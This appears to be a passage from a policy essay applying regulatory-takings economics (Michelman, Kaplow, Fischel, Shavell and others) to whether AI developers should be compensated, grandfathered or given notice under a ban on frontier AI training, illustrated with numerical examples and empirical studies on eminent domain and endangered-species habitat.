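The companies' own warnings make that suspicion harder to sustain. When the head of an AI company says its models are becoming dangerously capable, critics can hardly claim that politicians invented the danger. The warnings also weaken any claim that a ban came as a surprise. Michelman, like Shapiro, thinks that a buyer who knew of the risk was already compensated through a lower price. He compares someone who buys scenic land while the public is debating whether to ban building there to someone who holds a losing sweepstakes ticket.

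A chief executive who calls for regulation has not agreed to a ban, and does not speak for rival companies or for an engineer who joined years earlier. Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that the company thought speaking out about safety could make it a target. If a government cited a company's warnings as a reason not to pay it, other companies would have a reason to keep quiet about the dangers they found.

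Warnings from the government need more scrutiny. Michelman describes an official who spends a decade reminding builders that a highway is planned, so that they will leave the land empty and cheap, but never offers to buy it. A legislator could likewise talk about a ban for years, partly to reduce the eventual claims.

Whether developers have any claim also depends on whom they were endangering when they invested. Michelman thinks that someone who opens a brickworks in a pleasant residential neighbourhood takes something from the neighbours, and has no right to payment when the government closes it. He is scathing about a 1915 case in which a city grew to surround a brickyard that had started far from any homes. The order to stop making bricks cut the land's value from $800,000 to $60,000, and the owner received nothing.

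Like the remote brickyard, an early AI data centre may have harmed nobody when it opened. But the brickmaker did not build the city that surrounded him, while AI developers are building the systems that a ban's supporters fear. Their claim to compensation therefore looks weaker than his, and weaker still for data centres they built after warning of the danger themselves.

### What it would cost to settle the claims

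Chips are fairly easy to value because people buy and sell them. Companies rarely sell model weights separately, so officials would have to estimate how long a model would have kept its lead, what customers would have paid for it and what it could still lawfully earn. The company would know far more about all this than the officials, and it would want a high figure.

Know-how would be even harder to value. Engineers carry much of it in their heads and might take it to new employers in permitted AI. A company might also have to reveal its training methods to prove what they were worth, and a government trying to stop those methods from spreading would not want them in a court file. Share prices would give only a rough check, because they swing so widely that the valuation date officials chose could greatly change the size of a claim.

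Michelman also includes the cost of settling every other claim that officials could not easily tell apart from the first. If a developer can recover the value of an idle data centre, the landlord, the power supplier and the firm that installed the cooling will seek compensation too. Companies harmed by unrelated laws may do the same.

Fischel also counts the overbuilding that compensation encourages and the harm done by the taxes that fund it. Higher taxes lead people to work less or rearrange their affairs to avoid them, and this harm grows faster than the tax rate. He cites a suggestion by the legal scholar Daniel Farber that settlement costs should include the disappointment of environmentalists who see the government pay people they think undeserving. Many taxpayers would surely feel the same about compensating AI billionaires.

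In Fischel's account, a law that burdens only a few owners produces high demoralization costs and low settlement costs, because the government can compensate a few people cheaply. A law that burdens nearly everyone produces low demoralization costs and high settlement costs. This explains why governments might compensate small groups but not large ones. A ban on frontier AI does not fit the pattern, because a small number of companies could claim enormous compensation.

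Suppose a ban destroys $1 trillion of value and the government covers half of it. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 20 cents in lost output, the taxes alone add $100 billion to settlement costs. Suppose instead that the government refuses to pay, and investors in permitted AI, medicine and energy respond by abandoning $50 billion of projects a year, each worth 10% more than it would have cost. The economy loses $5 billion a year rather than $50 billion, because the money and labour go to other uses.

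If the fear lasted for ever, that loss would be worth $100 billion today at a discount rate of 5%, equal to the cost of the taxes. If it faded after five years, the loss would be worth about $22 billion. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much, and for how long, a refusal would have to frighten other investors before it cost more than compensation on this scale. Severe distress among the losers could also make refusal cost more than compensation, so it is important to know how strongly people feel.

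### Evidence on how people react

Michelman saw that asking the losers directly would not work. They may not know how demoralized they will be, and anyone who hopes for a payment has a reason to exaggerate.

Kaplow accepts that people may feel bad when the government takes someone's home and pays nothing. He treats this as a taste like any other, which counts towards welfare as far as evidence shows it is real and strong. He questions how strong it would be if no law required compensation and private insurance were better developed. If much of the distress arises because people are used to compensation, a government could reduce it over time by paying less often, though this would do little to console people who lost money during the change.

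The public reaction to *Kelo v. City of New London* provides some evidence on demoralization costs. In that 2005 case, the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city force homeowners to sell so that it could redevelop their neighbourhood. Around 80 to 90% of the public disapproved, with little difference between political parties or income groups, even though the owners were entitled to the market price.

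*Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights* (Nadler and Diamond, 2008) reports two experiments designed to find out why. In the first, 568 volunteers imagined owning a $200,000 house that had been in the family for either two years or a hundred. The county wanted the land for a children's hospital, a shopping mall or an unstated purpose. It offered a similar house nearby and moving expenses, and could force a sale at the market price if the owner refused.

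| Response | Family owned the house for 2 years | Family owned it for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Would not sell at any price | 5.2% | 13.7% |
| Average extra payment demanded | $27,200 | $75,500 |

Only 19% of all the volunteers accepted the county's offer without asking for more. The purpose affected their moral judgements of the county's request, which they rated at 3.7 on a seven-point scale for a hospital and 2.8 for a mall. But the purpose made no clear difference to how much money they wanted.

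In the second experiment, 313 people first considered an offer from a private developer. They then learned that the deal had fallen through and that the government would force them to sell. Their average rating of how fair the move was to everyone involved fell from 4.5 to 2.6 on a nine-point scale. Compulsion probably explains much of the fall, but the terms were also worse, because the government offered only the market price and no longer mentioned a replacement property or moving expenses.

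These results support Michelman's belief that people react to more than the size of a financial loss. They are weaker evidence on his central question. Every owner in the experiments would have received at least the market price, so Nadler and Diamond measured resentment at a forced sale rather than at a refusal to pay. The volunteers were also considering homes, and long family ownership had the clearest effect on what they demanded. A founder might feel that kind of attachment to a model, but a pension fund would have no such attachment to its Nvidia chips.

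Fischel treats opposition to the American military draft as further evidence. He sees the draft as taking people's labour for less than its market price. Under the usual economic analysis, a draft is most wasteful when the army is small, because it then picks a few people almost at random and ignores what they could have earned elsewhere. Opposition should therefore have been greatest in the 1950s. Instead, it grew in the late 1960s, after the number of men drafted each year had risen from about 100,000 to about 300,000.

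He attributes this to demoralization. The real value of military pay had fallen while the danger had grown, many people doubted that the Vietnam War was worth fighting, and draftees under 21 could not vote until 1971. The doubts about the war are the most relevant to an AI ban, because investors who came to think that a ban protected nobody might resent it much more, even if it affected the same number of companies. However, this is one episode with several causes, and draftees' fear of dying is a poor guide to how shareholders feel about losing money.

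All of this work predates the frontier AI industry, so none of it measured demoralization among AI investors. A good study would look at investors' later decisions as well as their opinions. For instance, it could ask managers of medical or energy funds to choose between real projects after reading about the same AI ban with or without compensation. A fall in AI share prices would be much less informative, because it would reflect both demoralization and the profits lost to the ban itself.

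### Could a loser accept the refusal as fair?

Michelman also proposed a test of fairness for people who think justice involves more than adding up gains and losses. He took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that unequal treatment is just only if it can reasonably be expected to benefit everyone, including the person who does worst. Under Michelman's test, a refusal to compensate is fair if the loser ought to be able to see it as part of a consistent practice that exposes people like him to less long-run risk than consistently paying would.

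A patient loser compares two risks. If the government compensates generously, the cost of settling claims may force it to abandon useful laws, and everyone loses the benefits. But if it rarely compensates, he may suffer a concentrated loss so large that he never gets his share of those benefits.

A saver with a diversified pension could reasonably accept a practice of not compensating losses. Over a lifetime he gains from many safety laws and loses a little from some of them, and he would be worse off if the cost of settling every company's claim had blocked half of those laws. An engineer who loses her job and most of her savings on the same day has a stronger complaint. The argument assumes that burdens even out over time, but a ban this large might happen only once in her career, and the benefits of other laws might never make up for it.

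The fairness of refusing compensation also depends on how clearly the ban is worthwhile. Michelman thinks it unfair to impose painful losses without compensation when the gain is doubtful. People convinced that frontier AI threatens everyone could therefore defend a refusal more easily than people who support a ban only as a precaution.

Michelman's two tests usually agree, but not always. He gives the example of officials who close a wilderness area to aircraft and then to vehicles, which forces the owner of a small hunting camp to shut it down. Fairness requires the government to compensate the owner, but a government that cared only about total welfare might refuse if it expected few people to hear about the case. It could not refuse for that reason after a frontier AI ban, which would be among the most closely watched laws in the world.

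With AI, the tests are more likely to disagree in the other direction. Suppose a founder with a large, diversified fortune is so angry about an uncompensated ban that he stops funding new medicines. The lost medicines count in favour of paying people like him under the utilitarian test, however unreasonable his anger is. They do not count under the fairness test, because Michelman judges a refusal to compensate by what a patient and reasonable loser ought to accept.

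## How a duty to pay changes what governments do

A legislature that has to pay for a ban may decide differently from one that doesn't. Michelman's test and Kaplow's argument about overbuilding both take the government's choice as given. The test assumes that the government adds up a law's gains and losses honestly, and the argument treats the chance of a ban as a fact that investors must plan around.

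### Fiscal illusion

A government suffers from fiscal illusion when it ignores costs outside its budget. If a ban costs investors $1 trillion but the treasury nothing, such a government treats the ban as free.

A government with fiscal illusion passes a ban whenever the benefits exceed the compensation it must pay. If it owes no compensation, it will pass a ban with benefits of $400 billion even though investors lose $1 trillion. If it has to cover the whole loss, it passes only bans that are worth more than they cost investors. People who believe governments have fiscal illusion therefore want a legal duty to pay.

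The problem is that one payment affects the incentives of both the government and investors. Kaplow compares this to a road accident. A driver who must always pay for injuries has good reason to be careful, but a victim who will be compensated has less. Full compensation for a ban likewise makes the government careful and investors careless, while refusing to pay does the opposite.

*Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) describes a rule meant to give both governments and investors the right incentives. The state pays the full loss if the ban was not worth its cost, and nothing if it was. A government that wants to avoid paying will then pass only worthwhile bans, so if the rule works perfectly, the state never pays compensation. Investors who foresee this don't expect to be compensated, so they don't overbuild.

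A court applying this rule to a frontier AI ban would have to decide whether the ban had been worthwhile, which means estimating the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Kaplow's reply was that the natural remedy for a bad law is to stop it, and that applies here too, though he concedes that the prospect of damages might stop it just as well.

### Budgets and votes

Kaplow also points out that the government does not normally receive the benefits of its actions. An official who ignores investors' losses because they fall on other people might also ignore gains in public safety because those go to other people too. A duty to pay would then put all the costs in the budget and none of the benefits, and the government would do too little. To be consistent, it would also have to charge everyone who gained, which for an AI ban would mean charging people because the ban made them less likely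 to die.

A ban that cuts AI companies' profits also cuts the tax they pay, so the treasury shares the loss even if it compensates nobody. Preventing a catastrophe brings in no comparable new revenue.

Bell and Parchomovsky (2010), in *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation*, add that a government with fiscal illusion would never pay unless the law forced it to, yet governments often pay voluntarily. Germany's ministers offered money for idle lignite plants after protests. They evidently noticed a cost not yet in their budget because the people who would bear it complained.

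*Making Government Pay* (Levinson 2000) argues that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. Paying damages reduces a company's profit, whereas a politician who votes for compensation spends other people's money, so the payment affects the politician's decision only if it wins or loses support.

Even a perfectly representative government can make the wrong decision when it has to pay compensation, as Levinson shows with an example along these lines. A hundred taxpayers vote on a law that would cost one owner $1,000, and each must contribute $10 to compensate him if it passes. If 51 of them value the law at $11 and 49 value it at $1, it passes, although it is worth only $610 in total. If 51 value it at $5 and 49 value it at $30, the majority votes it down, although it is worth $1,725.

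Taxpayers may also barely notice the cost. Compensation of $500 billion is roughly $1,500 for each person in the United States. If the government borrowed the money and repaid it over thirty years, the cost per person would be about $50 a year, plus interest. Agency officials might even welcome the expense, since according to one theory of bureaucracy, large budgets bring them power and prestige.

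Kaplow cites one piece of evidence that a duty to pay restrains governments. A 1979 study by Joseph Cordes and Burton Weisbrod found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements, which fits the idea that compensation makes building less attractive. But a legislature voting once on frontier AI is in a very different position from a highway department, which chooses among many similar projects with a limited budget.

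### Too many bans or too few?

Most of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to people who have little say in whether governments prevent it. Suppose a ban reduced the risk by an amount worth $3 trillion in total, spread evenly across everyone now alive. About one person in twenty-five lives in the United States, so Americans would receive about $120 billion of the benefit. If Congress weighed only that $120 billion against $1 trillion of losses, mostly to American investors, it would reject a ban worth three times its cost. Future generations would also benefit and can't vote, so counting them widens the gap between the total benefit and the part Congress considers.

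The AI companies are few and each would lose a great deal, so they can organise easily. In the theory associated with the economist Mancur Olson, a small group like this often defeats a much larger one whose members each have little at stake. Voters would also find it hard to see that a ban had worked, because its supporters couldn't point to the disaster they had prevented.

All this suggests that a government would be too reluctant to ban frontier AI, and that a duty to pay would make it more so. But many of the losses from a ban would also be diffuse. If frontier AI would have produced new medicines, the patients who go without them are scattered around the world, and many have not been born. They are no better organised than the people a ban would protect. Compensating shareholders would not put these patients' losses in the budget, so a duty to pay could lead the government to overlook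 what may be the largest loss from a ban.

Public fear could also push the government toward a ban. After a frightening accident, a majority might support one that made each of them feel slightly safer and ruined a few companies they already disliked. Kaplow observes that a majority can exploit a minority or a small group can block a majority, and that either of these opposite problems can dominate, depending on the setting.

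In the United States, the value of a duty to pay may depend on which branch of government acts. Congress was unlikely to pass the Sanders and Casar bill, but officials got Anthropic's newest models switched off in an afternoon. A duty to pay is more useful as a check on hurried executive orders than on a statute that has to survive months of lobbying. But it might also make an official hesitate in a real emergency.

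### Protection against majorities

William Fischel and Perry Shapiro imagined citizens who choose the rules before they know whom a law will hurt. In their model, as Miceli and Segerson present it, n people own identical plots of land. They first choose a compensation rule, then decide how many plots, s, the state will take. Each owner invests x before learning whose plots the state will take.

Each person therefore has the same chance, p = s/n, of losing a plot worth V. If the public project gives every citizen a benefit of G(s), compensation is C and the tax to fund it is T, each person expects to end up with

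(1 − p)V + pC − T + G(s) − x.

The tax has to cover the payments, so T equals pC. The two terms cancel, and compensation disappears from the calculation. The citizens take land until

nG′(s) = V,

meaning that the last plot taken is worth as much to the whole community as it was to its owner. They make this choice whether the rule is full payment or none, because each of them might be the loser.

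The result no longer holds once people know whether a law will help or hurt them. Suppose a law would give each of 100 citizens a benefit worth 5 and cost one of them 1,000. Before they know who the loser is, each faces an average loss of 10 for a gain of 5, so they all reject it. Once they know, the other 99 have reason to vote for it. If the law requires those 99 to compensate the loser in full, each has to pay about 10, so they reject it again.

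Most voters know they will never own an AI company, so they are in the position of the 99. The comparison is weaker for the millions who hold AI shares through a pension, because they would bear part of the loss.

Saul Levmore, whose work Bell and Parchomovsky discuss, would look at the size and political power of the group that loses. He thinks the government should compensate a single business for price controls, but usually not a whole industry that can defend itself in politics. By this reasoning, an AI developer would have a better claim to compensation if it alone were shut down than if a ban covered all developers.

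Such protection is hard to write into law. Kaplow warns that officials can often avoid a narrow rule, for example by regulating an asset so heavily that they don't need to seize it. A rule broad enough to prevent this might require a government to pay compensation for almost everything it does.

### Protection against corruption

Officials who can destroy the value of someone's property can also demand something in return for leaving it alone. Bell and Parchomovsky argue that the main purpose of compensation is to make this threat ineffective. In their argument, what politicians get can be a campaign donation or a contract for a friend, and need not be cash.

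The owner of the data centre that would lose $5 billion in a ban would pay up to that much to stop an official from closing it without compensation. With $3 billion of compensation, the owner would pay at most $2 billion, and with $5 billion, nothing. If compensation rose to $6 billion, the owner would gain $1 billion from the closure and might offer the official a share for closing it. Bell and Parchomovsky therefore object to laws like Indiana's, which gives homeowners 150% of the market value when the state takes their home.

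Compensating the losers from a ban does not change what the winners would pay to get it. A company selling permitted AI might offer a politician a lot of money to shut down its competitors, and it would offer as much whether or not the treasury then compensated those competitors. Only a charge on the company's gains would reduce the offer.

The theory fits frontier AI imperfectly. Bell and Parchomovsky designed it mainly for the physical seizure of property. They find that full compensation works best for owners without political influence, and that its effect is unpredictable for powerful owners, who plainly include large AI developers. If a company can punish a politician at the next election, the prospect of angering it by refusing compensation may be enough to deter the politician from acting against it.

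The danger also depends on how much discretion officials have. A fixed limit on the size of training runs gives an official few favors to sell, because it applies to everyone. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill would require officials to make decisions about individual companies, and a small developer waiting for approval might be easy to pressure for money or favors. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would probably help that developer, but compensation for a general ban would not help it much.

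### Paying to get a law passed

Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2021) start from the familiar political problem of losers blocking a reform even though the winners would gain more than the losers would lose. One solution is to pay the losers to stop blocking it, which political scientists call a buyout.

Masur and Nash explain that Levmore challenges Kaplow's comparison between a reform with relief and the same reform without it, because the losers may be able to block a reform that offers them no relief. Suppose a ban would be worth $800 billion after all its costs, but only $650 billion with compensation. Kaplow would prefer the ban without compensation. If the companies can block that ban, however, the choice is between a compensated ban worth $650 billion and no ban.

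Trebilcock's 2014 book *Dealing with Losers* considers explicit compensation alongside grandfathering and gradual or postponed change. An extract in Policy Options describes seven case studies meant to show how important such measures are to getting reforms through. Trebilcock notes that governments have privatised state companies and expanded environmental and safety rules since the 1980s, often against concentrated opposition. He credits leaders who softened the losses and also appealed to the public's values. Campaigners for an AI ban have an obvious way to appeal to values, since they are asking people to protect their families.

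Buying off AI companies might be harder than buying off the owners of old power stations. A pension fund should be content to be paid the value of its shares, but a founder who believes that advanced AI will cure diseases, or who wants to be the one to build it, may keep fighting the ban no matter how much the government offers.

People who can stop the ban may also demand more than they would lose from it. Bell and Parchomovsky point out that owners who know they can block a project have no reason to settle for what it costs them, and can ask for anything up to the project's full value. If the government will pay such people voluntarily, it doesn't need a law that makes it pay. The political argument therefore supports bargaining with those who can stop the ban, but gives no reason to pay the cooling contractor, who can't.

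Timothy Brennan and James Boyd built a model in which politicians seek support from owners, taxpayers and people who want the regulation. Compensation makes owners less hostile to the regulation and taxpayers more hostile. If owners and supporters have equal influence, the government makes the right decision without paying anyone. It should compensate owners if they have much more influence than supporters, and charge them a penalty if they have much less, so that they resist harder. In this model, whether to compensate AI companies depends on whether they have more influence than the ban's supporters.

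### What buyouts encourage

Kaplow asks why compensation would win over opponents of good laws more than opponents of bad ones. He sees some reason for optimism, because only a good law produces enough gain to compensate every loser. But governments may compensate just the losers with influence.

Suppose a ban would bring its supporters $400 billion, cost AI companies $300 billion and cost their customers another $300 billion. It would do $200 billion more harm than good. But if the supporters funded a $300 billion payment to the companies, they would still be $100 billion ahead. The companies would drop their opposition, and the ban could pass even though the customers, who had no say in the deal, would still lose $300 billion.

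Buyouts also reward companies for becoming so powerful that governments have to buy them out. If a ban would cost AI companies $1 trillion, a campaign that lowered its chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion to them. A promise to cover half the loss would reduce that to $5 billion. But once a ban looked certain, a campaign that raised the covered share from 50% to 51% would be worth $10 billion. Companies would therefore have less reason to lobby against the ban and more reason to lobby for a larger payment. If the law fixed the government's duty to pay, companies would instead contest how officials value the assets.

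Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato argue that guaranteed relief reduces lobbying, because companies needn't fight as hard to keep a favourable law if its repeal won't hurt them. Kaplow replies that the guarantee makes the favourable law more valuable, so companies will lobby harder to get it. His reply is strong for a data centre tax break but weaker for frontier training, which was lawful before anyone lobbied for it. It would still apply to a statute that gave developers new legal protection.

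A government that favours AI could also exploit a duty to pay by encouraging companies to build as much as possible. Its successors would then owe more compensation if they imposed a ban, even after voters had rejected the earlier government's policy.

Masur and Nash warn that companies that win relief will lobby to preserve and extend it. The danger is greater with an exemption, which earns a company money every year, than with a single payment. They suggest that in many cases the legislature should decide whether to give relief and let an independent agency choose its form and recipients, because lobbying might then achieve less.

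### The cost of raising the money

In the example for Michelman's test, taxes did 20 cents of harm for each dollar raised. At 30 cents, a payment of $500 billion would cost the economy $150 billion beyond the transfer. Both rates are illustrative.

Compensation for other regulations could be this large too. Miceli and Segerson cite a 1997 estimate that compensating American landowners for restrictions on developing wetlands could cost $350 billion to $400 billion in 1994 dollars. Courts have generally not required the government to pay this compensation.

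Some reforms help fund the compensation paid to those who lose from them. If a government compensates the owners of a protected industry and then opens it to competition, the economy may grow and bring in more tax. A ban on frontier AI would not raise tax revenue in this way.

Paul Pecorino adapted Brennan and Boyd's model and found that when taxes damage the economy, the state should pay only enough compensation to overcome a bias in its own decisions, and nothing if that bias is small.

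The tax cost can make a good ban not worth passing. Let g be the share of investors' loss that the state must cover and t the extra cost of each tax dollar. If investors' losses are the ban's only other cost, it is worthwhile without payment when G is greater than L, and with payment only when

G > L + tgL.

If a ban causes $1 trillion in losses, the government compensates half of them, and t is 0.3, the ban's benefits have to exceed $1.15 trillion. If the benefits are $1.1 trillion, even a perfectly careful government would have to drop the ban because of the duty to pay.

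Less careful governments can make larger mistakes. The table compares two governments that count only a quarter of the ban's benefits, because the rest go to foreigners and future people. The first has fiscal illusion, so it counts only the $500 billion payment as a cost. The second gives full weight to whatever the companies lose, because they lobby hard, but only a quarter weight to taxpayers' costs, which are spread across many people.

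| Ban's benefits ($ trillion) | Net gain if nobody is paid ($ trillion) | Net gain if the state pays half ($ trillion) | Government with fiscal illusion | Government under heavy lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.75 | Passes it only without a duty to pay | Never passes it |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | Passes it only without a duty to pay | Never passes it |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | Passes it only without a duty to pay | Never passes it |
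| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.85 | Passes it either way | Passes it only with a duty to pay |

The duty stops the government with fiscal illusion from imposing a harmful ban worth $0.4 trillion, but it also stops it from imposing one worth $1.8 trillion that would have left the world $650 billion better off even after the cost of the taxes. The same duty allows the government under heavy lobbying to impose the best ban in the table, because it halves the loss the companies are fighting to avoid.

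Full compensation would help the second government further. The companies would have no reason left to oppose a ban, and the government would pass any ban worth more than $1.3 trillion, the same threshold at which a ban becomes worth having if the state must pay in full. This result depends on taxpayers and the ban's beneficiaries having equal influence, as Brennan and Boyd's model also implies. If the $1 trillion payment became an election issue and taxpayers' costs counted in full, the ban would have to be worth $5.2 trillion to pass.

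## Announcing and phasing in a ban

Compensation for a frontier AI ban could be expensive, so a legislature might prefer to give investors time to adjust instead of paying them. It could announce the ban long before it takes effect, tighten the limits in steps, or exempt existing investments. These choices influence what companies build and train before the ban takes full effect.

### When the loss begins

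Asset values fall as soon as a ban becomes more likely, so Kaplow treats an announcement that changes the odds of a law in the same way as the law itself. For example, the data centre that is worth $12 billion without a ban and $7 billion under one loses value when an announcement makes a ban more likely.

| News | Chance of a ban | Value ($ billion) | Fall since the previous stage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
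| Nobody has proposed a ban | 0% | 12 | – |
| A senator introduces a bill | 5% | 11.75 | 0.25 |
| Party leaders support it | 40% | 10 | 1.75 |
| One chamber passes it | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| It becomes law | 100% | 7 | 1 |

Four-fifths of the loss in value occurs before the ban becomes law. Falling values should discourage construction, as Kaplow would want. But news of the expected ban also encourages companies to pursue any project they can finish before the deadline, if the law will let them keep the result.

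Announcing a ban in advance can make training runs profitable that would otherwise lose money. Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion and gives the developer a lead worth $200 million a month. Rivals normally catch up after four months, so the run would earn $800 million, less than it cost. The government then announces that frontier training will end in a year and that existing models may stay in use. If nobody can lawfully train a better model for the next three years, the lead is worth $7.2 billion. Even if five companies each do such a run and split that income equally, each earns $1.44 billion, which is more than its run cost.

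Notice would also give companies a reason to move chips they already have from serving customers to training before the deadline, because afterward they could still serve customers but could no longer train.

### Woodpeckers and wetlands

Economists have measured this kind of rush among American landowners. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, owners could not damage the habitat of a listed species living on their land. An owner whose forest might attract an endangered bird could legally avoid the restriction by cutting the trees before the bird arrived. A 1996 guide from the National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique. The Trump administration has since eliminated the definition of "harm" that made habitat destruction illegal, according to Stanford's *Endangered Species Act ‘harm’ rule, explained* (2026).

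*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) looks for early cutting in the North Carolina pine forests where the red-cockaded woodpecker lives. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and may travel up to fifteen miles to find a new home. Under federal guidelines from 1985, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Giving up the timber on 200 acres cost between $30,000 and $200,000.

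Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private plots from 1984–85 and 1989–90, and owners had cut 385 of the plots by the second survey. To measure how likely woodpeckers were to move in, they counted woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They also allowed for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the land and the type of owner. The table shows the estimated chance that an owner cut a stand of trees during the period.

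| Age of the trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

The higher figure of 171 colonies is the average for plots in the Sandhills, where woodpeckers are most common. Owners there also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few colonies did. Lueck and Michael think a small number of owners probably changed their plans drastically. One of them, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80.

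They estimate that owners in the state's southern coastal plain cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of mature pine to avoid the law, and that this land might have housed 25 to 76 colonies. The effect was statistically significant when they counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within 5, possibly because the law already prevented some of the owners closest to the birds from cutting. The study can't show whether the Act helped or hurt the woodpecker overall, because the Act also protected forests where the birds already lived.

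Later evidence is mixed. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had relaxed the woodpecker rules, and from 1995 it promised owners no further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of birds. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, found that publishing a habitat map lowered the value of the land on it and brought development forward by about a year. But *The Cost of Species Protection* (Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Act's effects on land markets are probably minor, except perhaps in a few places where land is scarce and local rules add to the burden.

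Lueck and Michael mention a smaller episode that more closely resembles an announced ban. In the spring of 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year.

AI developers would have much more money at stake than these landowners, and they follow politics closely. But a frontier training run takes months and a huge number of chips, which limits how many runs a company could finish before a deadline.

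Like the Sanders and Casar bill, the woodpecker rule applied only if something turned up on the owner's property. Landowners cut down trees to keep the bird away. A developer that would lose its model if tests revealed a precursor characteristic might likewise stop testing.

### Setting a cut-off date

A rush to invest is profitable only if the law treats last-minute investments like older ones. A legislature can prevent the rush by setting a cut-off date, after which new investment does not qualify for relief. If that date is no later than the announcement, nobody can respond to the announcement by investing in time to qualify. In the training example, the ban would take effect after a year but would exempt only models finished by the day of the announcement. A developer that started a six-month run the next day could use the new model for only six months before the ban took effect. It would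 earn the usual $800 million before rivals caught up, and the run would lose money again.

Tax law provides a precedent. Hasen notes that changes to tax law often apply from the day the government announced them. But he adds that they typically fix a rule that was not working as Congress intended, so they are closer to clarifying the old law than to changing policy. A frontier AI ban would change policy, and companies would object more strongly to backdating it.

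A cut-off date set on the day of the official announcement may be too late if the news gets out earlier. In the twenty days between the announcement of Sanders' bill and its unveiling, a company could have started a training run or signed a contract for chips, though it could not have trained a frontier model. An earlier cut-off date would catch people who acted on advance information, but also companies that had heard nothing and invested in good faith, so it should fall only shortly before the announcement.

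A cut-off date in a bill has little effect if the bill is unlikely to pass. A developer that gives the bill a 5% chance of passing will mostly ignore the date, and probably should, since otherwise any member of Congress could halt the industry by introducing a bill. The date becomes a stronger deterrent as the bill gains support.

The law also needs a test of which projects it protects that officials can check. They could use computing records to tell whether a company had finished training a model by a certain date. Data centres are harder to judge, because construction takes years and companies sign contracts throughout. If the law protected every project that had "started", companies might break ground on sites they had no firm plans to use.

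Kaplow's scheme would end all future relief and pay investors only for the loss that announcing this causes. Like a cut-off date, it stops investors from increasing their payment by building more, because the payment depends on what they own on the day of the announcement. But officials would have to know how much relief each investor had expected, and every investor would claim to have expected full compensation.

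### How Kaplow ranks the forms of relief

Kaplow argues that forms of relief worth the same to investors distort earlier investment in the same way. A company that expects an exemption for its data centre has as much reason to overbuild as one that expects an equally valuable payment. Full compensation, a permanent exemption and an endless delay have the same effect on investment before the law passes, but they differ in what they allow companies to do afterwards.

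| Form of relief | Existing data centres | New data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Stop frontier training at once | May not do it |
| Grandfathering | Continue as before | May not do it |
| Partial application | Continue under a looser limit | May train under the same looser limit |
| Delay | Continue until the deadline | May train until the deadline |

For a product that does harm, Kaplow ranks compensation first and grandfathering second, because grandfathering allows the old harm to continue. Delay and partial application come last, because they usually allow new harm as well. He finds most delays hard to justify except on administrative grounds, because the government could give existing investors an exemption worth as much as the delay without extending it to new investors.

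Of the two lowest-ranked forms, Kaplow often prefers partial application to delay, citing work by the economist George Zodrow. Many reforms have diminishing returns, so applying 90% of a reform at once may achieve nearly all of its benefit, while a delay that spares investors a tenth of their loss gives up roughly a tenth of the benefit. Phase-ins combine partial application and delay, and rank between them.

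This reasoning may not hold for frontier AI. If the danger begins at a certain scale of training, a limit ten times too high might prevent none of it, and a short delay followed by the right limit would be safer. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, which is one reason they set their own limit so low.

The ranking is reversed for administrative costs. Officials must value each investment to pay compensation, but they only need to tell old investments from new ones to grant exemptions. A delay for everyone doesn't require even that, and giving no relief is simplest. These differences may help explain why governments seldom pay compensation outside land seizures and often grant exemptions and delays, although Kaplow also blames politics.

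### When an exemption is worth more than the loss

Grandfathering can leave investors better off than if the law had never changed. Suppose a ban stops new data centres from doing frontier training but exempts an existing one worth $12 billion. With no new competitors, its owner can charge more, and its value rises to $14 billion. Without the exemption, the ban would have reduced its value to $7 billion. The exemption is therefore worth $7 billion to the owner, equivalent to compensation of 140% for the $5 billion loss the ban would otherwise have caused.

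Kaplow models relief that exceeds the loss by letting g, the share of the loss that the state covers, rise above one. In the worked example from his overinvestment argument, a developer that expects relief worth 140% of the loss builds about $21 billion worth, compared with $20 billion under full compensation. The developer would also have a reason to lobby for the ban.

### Shavell's defence of exemptions

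Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, defends exempting those who complied with an earlier rule from a new one if changing would cost more than the added benefit is worth. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the law required, and a better and cheaper one is now available. A new factory should buy the better one. But the old factory already removes much of its smoke, so replacing its scrubber would bring only a small improvement for the full price of a new device. This argument for an exemption does not depend on protecting investors.

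In one of his examples, an old safety device leaves a 7% chance of an accident that would cost $700,000. A new device costs $20,000 and would reduce the chance to 5%. The new device would prevent $14,000 of harm on average, so the owner should keep the old one. If the accident would instead cost $900,000, and a $22,000 device would reduce the chance to 4%, the owner should switch, because this would prevent $27,000 of harm on average. The case for an exemption is weaker if the old device is expensive to maintain or has a good resale price.

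Shavell thinks Kaplow's objection to grandfathering is right when people must pay for any harm they do. He thinks it is misleading when a regulator tells them which precautions to take, because an exemption could not have distorted the choice of an owner who was required to install a particular scrubber. This argument gives little support for exempting AI developers, who chose for themselves how many data centres to build and how large a model to train. Shavell also accepts that the prospect of an exemption can lead companies to enter a harmful activity early.

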